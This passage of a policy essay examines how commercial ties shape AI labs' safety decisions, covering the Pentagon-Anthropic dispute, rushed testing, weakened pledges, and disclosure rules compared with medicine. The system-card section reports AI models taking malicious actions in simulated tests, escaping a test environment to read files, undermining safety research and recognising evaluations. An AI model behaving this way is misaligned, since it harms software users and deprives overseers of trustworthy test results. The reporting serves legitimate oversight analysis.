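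It is less certain that the Southwest contract caused any of this. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they had not taken part in the negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. Boeing also had other reasons to avoid simulator training, and might have made the same design choices without promising Southwest any money. It had promised its other customers that their pilots would not need simulator training either, and simulators were scarce. Even in January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots.

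Boeing's engineers could have been influenced by the contract without reading it. Once managers had made "no simulator" a rule of the programme, staff could follow it without knowing how much failing to meet it would cost the company. The contract is strong evidence that Boeing had put a price on a stricter safety requirement, but weak evidence that the price changed a particular design.

The FAA had the final say on pilot training, so Boeing stood to gain financially by persuading a regulator. An AI lab usually makes the equivalent judgment itself. If a lab promised a reseller a refund for every month a model was late, its own safety team could trigger the refund by asking for more tests. The closest known terms at Anthropic are the revenue targets attached to Google's financing, which don't depend on a test result.

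### Microsoft's early use of GPT-4

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it access to models before their public release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2022. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such releases, but Kokotajlo said it had not approved the test.

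Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, adds that an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

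Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited number of users in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to integrate GPT-4 more slowly because the model needed more training to reduce strange and inaccurate answers.

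In this case, the partner is the best explanation for the hasty release. Microsoft ran the Indian tests and chose the launch date for its own product, and OpenAI reportedly wanted more time even though it had commercial reasons to move fast. Microsoft also had a separate reason for its haste, its rivalry with Google. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

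The consequences seem to have been limited. The Indian tests were small, and a search engine being rude is much less serious than the dangers that safety frameworks cover. But the episode shows how a partner's contractual access can weaken a safety procedure. The joint board could review only releases that were brought to it, and it approved the tests afterwards, when a refusal could no longer have protected the people who had already used the model.

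### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft also signed a contract whose value depended on a technical judgment about whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do, and OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI.

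The companies have changed these terms several times. The table is based on their announcements, except for the 2023 definition, which The Information reported in December 2024.

| Date of terms | How the companies would know that OpenAI had reached AGI | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | It would have no rights to the AGI technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI would have systems capable of earning its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | It would have no rights to the AGI technology |
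| October 2025 | A panel of independent experts would check OpenAI's declaration | Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end, and so would its rights to confidential research methods, but it would keep its licence to models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | The payments no longer depend on a declaration | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology has advanced |

The original clause was a safety measure, meant to keep the most powerful technology under a nonprofit's control and out of investors' reach. But it also gave both companies a financial interest in the scientific question of whether AGI had been achieved. OpenAI could escape a costly agreement by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit if the declaration came late or never. The 2023 definition made a dispute less likely but had little to do with risk, since a model could be very dangerous without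 earning $100 billion.

The clause may also have affected what OpenAI published. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had held back an internal paper proposing five levels of AI ability, and that some people involved saw the Microsoft contract as one of the obstacles. Placing current models on a scale leading to AGI could have made it harder for OpenAI to argue later about when AGI had arrived. OpenAI replied that the document was an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper. Wired relied on unnamed sources, but if its account is right, a commercial tie helped delay the publication of research on AI capabilities.

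The clause's main financial effect now appears to be over. Outsiders can't be sure that none of it remains, because the companies have announced the main terms but haven't published the whole contract. OpenAI's own ambition explains the clause's history at least as well as pressure from Microsoft does. In 2019, OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money and computing power. Later it wanted the freedom to raise money and buy computing power elsewhere, and it gave up parts of the clause in return.

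### Shorter tests

OpenAI has also faced complaints that it tests its models too quickly. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been given up to six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

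A simple model shows how much that answer could matter. Suppose a model has one dangerous behaviour, which testers need four weeks to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it at any moment. If r is the average number of discoveries per week, here 0.25, the chance of finding the behaviour within t weeks is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Testers would then have a 22% chance of finding the problem in one week and a 99.8% chance in 26 weeks. If automation made them five times as fast, r would rise to 1.25 and one week would give them a 71% chance. Automation could make up for much of the lost time, but in this example testers would still miss the problem in more than a quarter of cases. Some problems may also take human imagination to find, and automation would speed up that work less.

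Competition with Google best explains the GPT-4o schedule. OpenAI presented the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times also blamed competition. Neither newspaper reported that Microsoft had asked for a faster launch. Microsoft did stand to gain, because it sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, but that doesn't show that it influenced the schedule.

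### Weaker pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified levels of danger, according to a July 2026 report described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The report was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Several of the reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, which might make their grades harsher, but readers can check the changes to the pledges against the companies' published policies.

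The best-known example is Anthropic's pledge to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, which was part of its policy until February 2026. The revised policy dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead". The version in force since July 2026 leaves Anthropic "free to take measures such as pausing", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) by AllMind, a financial software company.

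OpenAI gives the same reason in its policy. Its safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. A lab that cites its rivals may be sincere, but it may also cite them because that sounds more respectable than citing its investors.

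All four labs weakened their pledges, although Google DeepMind and Meta depend far less on outside partners than Anthropic and OpenAI do. This suggests that the main cause was something the labs share, such as competition, rather than partners' influence. However, large compute commitments make falling behind a rival more costly, so a partner could influence a pledge without mentioning it.

### The Pentagon's demand

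The clearest case of a customer asking an AI lab to drop a safety restriction involves the US military. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts both sides accept.

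Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its ordinary ones. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking operations, for example. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This is an ordinary safety judgment, based on a model's training and testing. The objection to surveillance was also about values and law. Anthropic thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

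The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument, since military commanders answer to elected leaders and may not want to depend on a supplier's permission during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed requiring officials to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Its restrictions were only written terms, because the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

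On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, using a label that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also threatened to do the opposite and declare Anthropic essential to national security, then compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

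Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

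Anthropic's weakened pledge on pausing was probably unrelated to Hegseth's ultimatum, though some observers connected the two because Anthropic published the pledge on the same day. The pledge did not concern military use, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's actual demand two days later.

### What the refusal put at risk

The Pentagon was a minor customer of Anthropic. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, payments under it would make up roughly 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. By an ordinary measure of customer concentration, such a buyer would have almost no influence.

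The government's power came from its ability to give orders to other companies. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract. Many of Anthropic's customers and suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, work for the military. If Hegseth's order had taken full effect, Anthropic might have lost computing capacity as well as sales.

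Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence that a lab can keep a restriction when a customer threatens it with large losses, but it does not show that Anthropic acted against its commercial interests overall. Many employees and customers had chosen the company because of its reputation for caution, and it could have lost some of them by giving in. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. According to company statements listed by AllMind, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April. The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation when it argued against a permanent injunction, but Judge Lin replied that a preliminary injunction had been protecting the company.

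### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. The limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, so it could change if the department changed its policy. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied regardless of what the law allowed.

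OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. These controls could work better in some cases than Anthropic's, which Anthropic had no means of enforcing. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". His criticism needs some caution because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken a customer from Anthropic, but outsiders can't test OpenAI's claims without the full contract.

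Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then added an explicit statement that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is some evidence that public criticism can strengthen a restriction after a commercial negotiation has left it weak. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

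All three explanations seem to apply to OpenAI's decision. The Pentagon demanded broad terms, Anthropic's exclusion gave OpenAI an opening, and OpenAI wanted government work. Competition made the Pentagon's pressure more effective, because Hegseth could threaten to replace Anthropic only if other labs were willing to accept the terms.

### Why accounts of the litigation differ

Some reports call the designation unlawful and others say a court has upheld it. Both are correct, because the government used two laws and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, 2026.

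| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | The designation under a defence procurement law, section 3252, and the wider bans announced on February 27 | A separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
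| Main ruling | August 27: the government retaliated unlawfully | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| What followed | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in early September | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the constitutional right to free speech, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The evidence for a security risk was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish the company across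 the whole economy.

The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. In September the majority decided that Hegseth had stayed within both the 2018 law and the Constitution, and found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

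On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not yet announced a decision. At that point, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but the California ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

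The difference between the rulings affects how much business other labs risk by saying no to a buyer. A lab with many customers can afford to lose one contract, but if the government can also label the lab a security risk, restricting one buyer's use could endanger sales to others.

The government also has powers that no ordinary customer has. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting labs to submit their most advanced models for a security review of up to 30 days before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who warned that officials could use such a process against companies they were clashing with, and who named Anthropic as an example. The reviews are voluntary and could catch dangers, but the government may be a lab's customer, its reviewer and its opponent in court at the same time.

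### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that commercial ties don't always lead to a hasty release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. It added about 150 organisations on June 2. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

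The danger was real, but perhaps narrower than the publicity suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic had strong reasons to sell the model at once. It was preparing to offer shares to the public, and it had enormous computing bills to cover. No partner is known to have objected to the restriction. But the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Each Mythos customer would have used chips that could otherwise serve customers of older models. The revenue Anthropic gave up each month was therefore closer to

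loss = K × (m − e)

Here K is the monthly cost of the computing capacity Anthropic would have moved to Mythos. The revenue from each dollar of that capacity is m if it runs Mythos and e if it runs existing models.

Suppose Mythos would have used $500 million of computing a month, taken from existing models that earned $1.72 in sales per dollar of computing, Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026. If Mythos had earned $2.50 per dollar, it would have brought in $1.25 billion a month, but the existing models would have lost $860 million in sales. The restriction would therefore have cost Anthropic $390 million a month, or about $800 million over nine weeks. If Anthropic had enough idle computing to run Mythos, it would have given up the full $1.25 billion a month. If Mythos had taken computing from the existing models and earned no more per dollar than they did, holding it back would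 have cost nothing in immediate sales.

Anthropic has not published the figures needed to replace these assumptions. The model appears to have used a lot of computing power. Fortune reported in March that a leaked draft announcement called it expensive to run. Anthropic set its price at $25 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its best public model. By September it was charging $10 and $50 for Mythos 5.1, according to AllMind. Lower running costs could explain part of that fall. If so, waiting also made the eventual release more profitable.

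The company's annualised revenue rose from just over $30 billion in early April to $47 billion in May, while Mythos was not publicly available. That growth made the restriction easier to afford, although customers might have spent even more if they could have bought the new model.

Commercial partners were also among the first to receive the model. The initial Glasswing group included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which invest in Anthropic or supply its computing. There is a good safety reason to include them, since they maintain software and equipment that much of the world uses, and a flaw in their products could harm millions of people. Anthropic also gave access to government agencies, including some in the administration it was suing, and offered national security customers free help.

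Still, early access made the delay less harmful to the partners. They could protect their own products and learn what the model could do months before most of their competitors. Resellers lost some sales in the meantime, but they had less reason to complain than if Anthropic had denied them access too. The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to withhold a valuable model from the public. Its willingness to withhold one from its largest partners would be tested more if they wanted to offer the model to their customers and Anthropic had spare capacity to run it.

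## What labs disclose, and what disclosure rules achieved in medicine

A lab can disclose its safety findings, such as a test its model failed, and its financial ties, such as who paid for that test. Outsiders can use the findings to check a release decision, and knowing the financial ties helps them decide how closely to check it. Medicine has had rules on disclosing both for years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

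### What recent system cards report

The system cards of autumn 2026 cover outside tests at length but include very little about money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five outside evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular (which tests hacking ability) and Gray Swan (which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model). Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not name these four, so readers can't judge how much the result proves.

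The card does include results that weaken OpenAI's case. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could have cheated on a hacking exercise by attacking an outside system, but it never tried. The UK institute built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%), such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but cautioned that the low rates were not substantial evidence, because it had only three days and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

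Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September, include summaries written by METR. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same with Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It adds on its website that it was not paid for the work and that Anthropic could review and edit its drafts before METR approved the final text. Another tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a software flaw to read files outside its test environment, but in the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic calls that tester only "a partner".

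| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Names five, but not four private organisations | Names METR, but its summary does not name another tester |
| Payment | Not mentioned in the accounts of outside tests | METR reports on its own site that it was unpaid |
| Length of access | Three days for Apollo, none given for SecureBio or Irregular | 10 business days for METR |

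The evidence on Google is older. Its November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 listed the UK institute and Apollo among the outside testers, but did not give payment terms or the length of their access. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared Anthropic's documentation with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Similar practices were common at the other two labs, and Anthropic gave more detail than either about how its models compared with competitors'.

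Simula also criticised how labs present bad news. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research. Anthropic reported this in its card, but under a reassuring headline, and Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Sponsored drug trials show a similar gap between results and conclusions, although one reader's view of a headline is much weaker evidence than a comparison of many trials.

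A disclosed number can also be too incomplete to use. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of audited conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card offers little estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore know that the tests are less trustworthy than before, but not whether they make the model look safer than it is.

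Disagreements are easier to find in the evaluators' own publications than in the cards. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concluded that catastrophic risk from its models' ability to automate AI research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That month, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic had again declined to trigger the threshold, days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9. METR (2026) had written its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card from observations dated September 23, before it finished that better-informed estimate.

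### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A lab that removes a passage to protect a trade secret or public safety must describe the kind of information it removed and why. But the law does not require outside testing, and labs that hire an evaluator don't have to disclose the fee or the contract. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day during the first nine months of 2026.

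New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely. It gives labs 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a serious safety incident, and it requires large labs to tell a new state office who their main owners are. That would reveal a partner's shares in a lab, but not its cloud contract, its commission on resales or its right to advance notice of decisions.

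The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more disclosure, but mostly to regulators rather than the public. Labs that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose the gravest risks. They attach any available reports from independent evaluators, or explain why none took part. The public may see only a summary. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1 and several times what Apollo had with Astra. It does not require labs to publish what they paid an evaluator.

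American securities law requires companies to disclose a lot about their finances but hardly anything about safety tests. A public company must report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but the accounting rule does not require it to name the customer, so Anthropic could leave its two largest customers of 2025 unnamed. Public companies must also describe deals in which a director, an executive or a large holder of voting shares has a material interest. That rule may not cover Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic are non-voting, but Anthropic has disclosed its main contracts with both because they matter to its business as a whole.

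The test in securities law is whether a fact would matter to a reasonable investor. A $1 million fee to an evaluator would equal 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, far too little to affect the share price, but it could be a large part of the evaluator's income. OpenAI has no public shares, so it files no such report. None of these four sets of rules requires a lab to disclose, alongside a safety result, the financial ties of the people who produced it.

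### Large customers and silence

*Customer Concentration and Public Disclosure* (Crawford, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that managers of US companies that relied more on a few large customers were less likely to publish forecasts of earnings and sales. The researchers argue that a large customer can ask for the information privately, so the company gains less by publishing it.

*Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies When Customer-Supplier Relationships Are at Risk* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that companies with major customers tended to hold back warnings about likely losses from lawsuits. Such warnings might have led those customers to look for another supplier. They are closer to safety findings than sales forecasts are, because disclosing a safety finding could also drive a buyer away.

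Both studies compare companies that differ in other ways. For example, a maker of aircraft parts has a few large customers and long contracts, so it may have less reason to forecast its sales than a clothing chain does. The studies also concern financial news, and nobody has repeated them with safety tests.

The research is more relevant to a lab's cloud partners than to Anthropic's widely spread customers, because some partners have contractual rights to a lab's confidential information. A partner that already knows a model's weaknesses doesn't need a frank system card, and may prefer a bland one because it resells the model.

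### What trial registration changed

Since 2000, researchers have been able to register clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US website, before they know the results. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Researchers name a registered trial's main outcome in advance, so readers can notice if the published article features a different one. Readers can also see that a trial exists even if nobody publishes it.

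*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The drop is 49 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 28 to 69, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

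Registration could have caused the drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In the study, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to switch, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have appeared positive, depending on whether the 12 included the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That range is close to the share before 2000.

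But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. All the later trials had registered in advance and none of the earlier ones had, so the data include no unregistered later trials for comparison. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have already found the treatments with large benefits and moved on to harder questions.

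The study also provides little evidence about commercial bias. A government agency funded every trial, and Kaplan and Irvin found no link between additional industry support and positive results. If registration did cause the drop, it worked by limiting the effect of researchers' ordinary wish to find something. That would still be useful at an AI lab, where the result testers hope for is often the one that would help the company's revenue.

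Registration works less well when nobody compares the plan with the report. For six weeks in 2015 and 2016, a team at Oxford checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its registered plan (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). Of 67 trials, only 9 reported their outcomes exactly as planned. Together, the others left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without declaring them. The team sent 58 letters of correction to the journals, which published fewer than half.

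Researchers have also been slow to report results. A 2007 US law requires them to post results for many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main measurements. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due, and found that 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them by the date of the check. The same group's public tracker later put the share with results at roughly three quarters. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, which suggests that commercial interest was not the main reason for lateness. The FDA can fine offenders thousands of dollars a day, but it did not issue its first formal notice of a violation until 2021.

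### Registers of payments to doctors

American law also requires direct disclosure of payments in medicine. Since 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report what they pay doctors, from meals to royalties, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Companies evidently kept paying doctors after disclosure began. They paid $12.1 billion to 57% of eligible physicians between 2013 and 2022, according to Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024) in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*.

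Few patients use the database. Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 American adults for *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (2017). Nearly two thirds had recently seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had received any. A later survey by some of the same researchers, *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), linked the database's launch to lower trust in doctors, including those who had taken nothing. A database that few patients consult can therefore lower trust in doctors generally without helping patients learn which ones took payments.

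The evidence on whether disclosure laws change prescribing is mixed. *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012) found that early laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors chose expensive brands over cheaper generics. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) found that under a later Massachusetts law, doctors prescribed fewer of the drugs examined than comparable doctors elsewhere. It suggests that doctors began to watch their own behaviour. Differences in how each state published the data may explain part of the disagreement.

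Payment registers have been most useful to investigators. In 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica used company payment records to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had failed to disclose in dozens of research articles that he had received millions of dollars from drug and health-care companies. Baselga resigned within days. Journals had relied on authors to declare their own ties, and the register let outsiders check those declarations against an independent record. AI has no equivalent, so readers must rely on the lab or the evaluator to disclose whether the lab paid for an evaluation.

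### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in jars they saw briefly from a distance. Each received advice from another student who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of the students they advised were told this.

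| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, listener unaware | Adviser gains from a high guess, listener aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess by listener | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made listeners more sceptical, but not enough to offset the rise in the advice. The gap between advice and guess grew by $2.67, while the advice rose by $4.00, so the average guess went up by $1.33. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers gave higher advice. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once listeners have been warned, and those who expect listeners to discount the advice can exaggerate to make up for it. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have heard, even when they know it is unreliable.

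The experiment involved strangers who would never deal with each other again, and later work suggests that this matters. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (2010), Koch and Schmidt varied the conditions and found that the harmful effect depended on advisers and listeners having little experience and no reputation to protect. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let listeners punish advisers at a cost to themselves, and disclosure together with that threat reduced the bias. AI evaluators have reputations and deal with the same few labs repeatedly, but readers of a system card have no way to punish anyone for a misleading one.

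Sah and Loewenstein (2014) made a more important change in *Nothing to Declare* by letting advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues had assigned conflicts to advisers who couldn't refuse them. When Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, most turned it down so that they could declare themselves free of conflicts. Epoch AI kept ownership of its next mathematics benchmark after its undisclosed tie to OpenAI became public, which is at least consistent with Sah and Loewenstein's result.

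Disclosure had weaker effects, in either direction, in field experiments than in laboratory ones. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues sent about half of 1,903 patients a letter about their doctor's industry ties before an appointment. The patients who were sent the letter learned more about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and were no more likely to miss the appointment.

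Experts do not necessarily make better use of disclosures. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal that randomized which reviewers saw authors' declarations. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations made no measurable difference to the reviewers' ratings. A reviewer who learns that a company paid for a study still doesn't know which result to doubt, or by how much. For the same reason, a statement in a system card that the lab paid its evaluator would be worth having, but readers could do little with it unless they could also check the tests.

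### A register of planned evaluations

Trial registration seems to offer more than a statement about payment, because it gives readers something specific to check. An AI version would be a public register of planned model evaluations. Before testing begins, the lab or its evaluator would file the test, the threshold that triggers a safeguard and the source of the money. An entry for an imaginary model could look like this:

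| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Break into 50 well-defended computer systems without human help |
| Model | Near-final version, with safeguards switched off |
| Effort | 20 attempts per system, with web access |
| Threshold | Success on 5 or more systems means that only vetted customers get access |
| Evaluator and funder | An outside nonprofit, for a flat fee of $400,000 from the lab |
| Other ties | The lab's main cloud supplier owns 10% of the lab and resells its models |
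| Time | 20 business days |
| Results due | On the day of release, or 30 days after testing if there is no release |

Each line limits a choice that a commercial tie could otherwise influence once the results are known. For example, fixing the effort in advance prevents a lab from stopping after one attempt per system because the model has failed so far. Without the last line, a lab might decide not to release a model and withhold its results, even though its staff could still be using the model internally.

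A register would also reveal how many tests lay behind a reassuring one. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and any one version of a test has a chance q of missing it. If a lab runs k independent versions, the chance that at least one misses the danger is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

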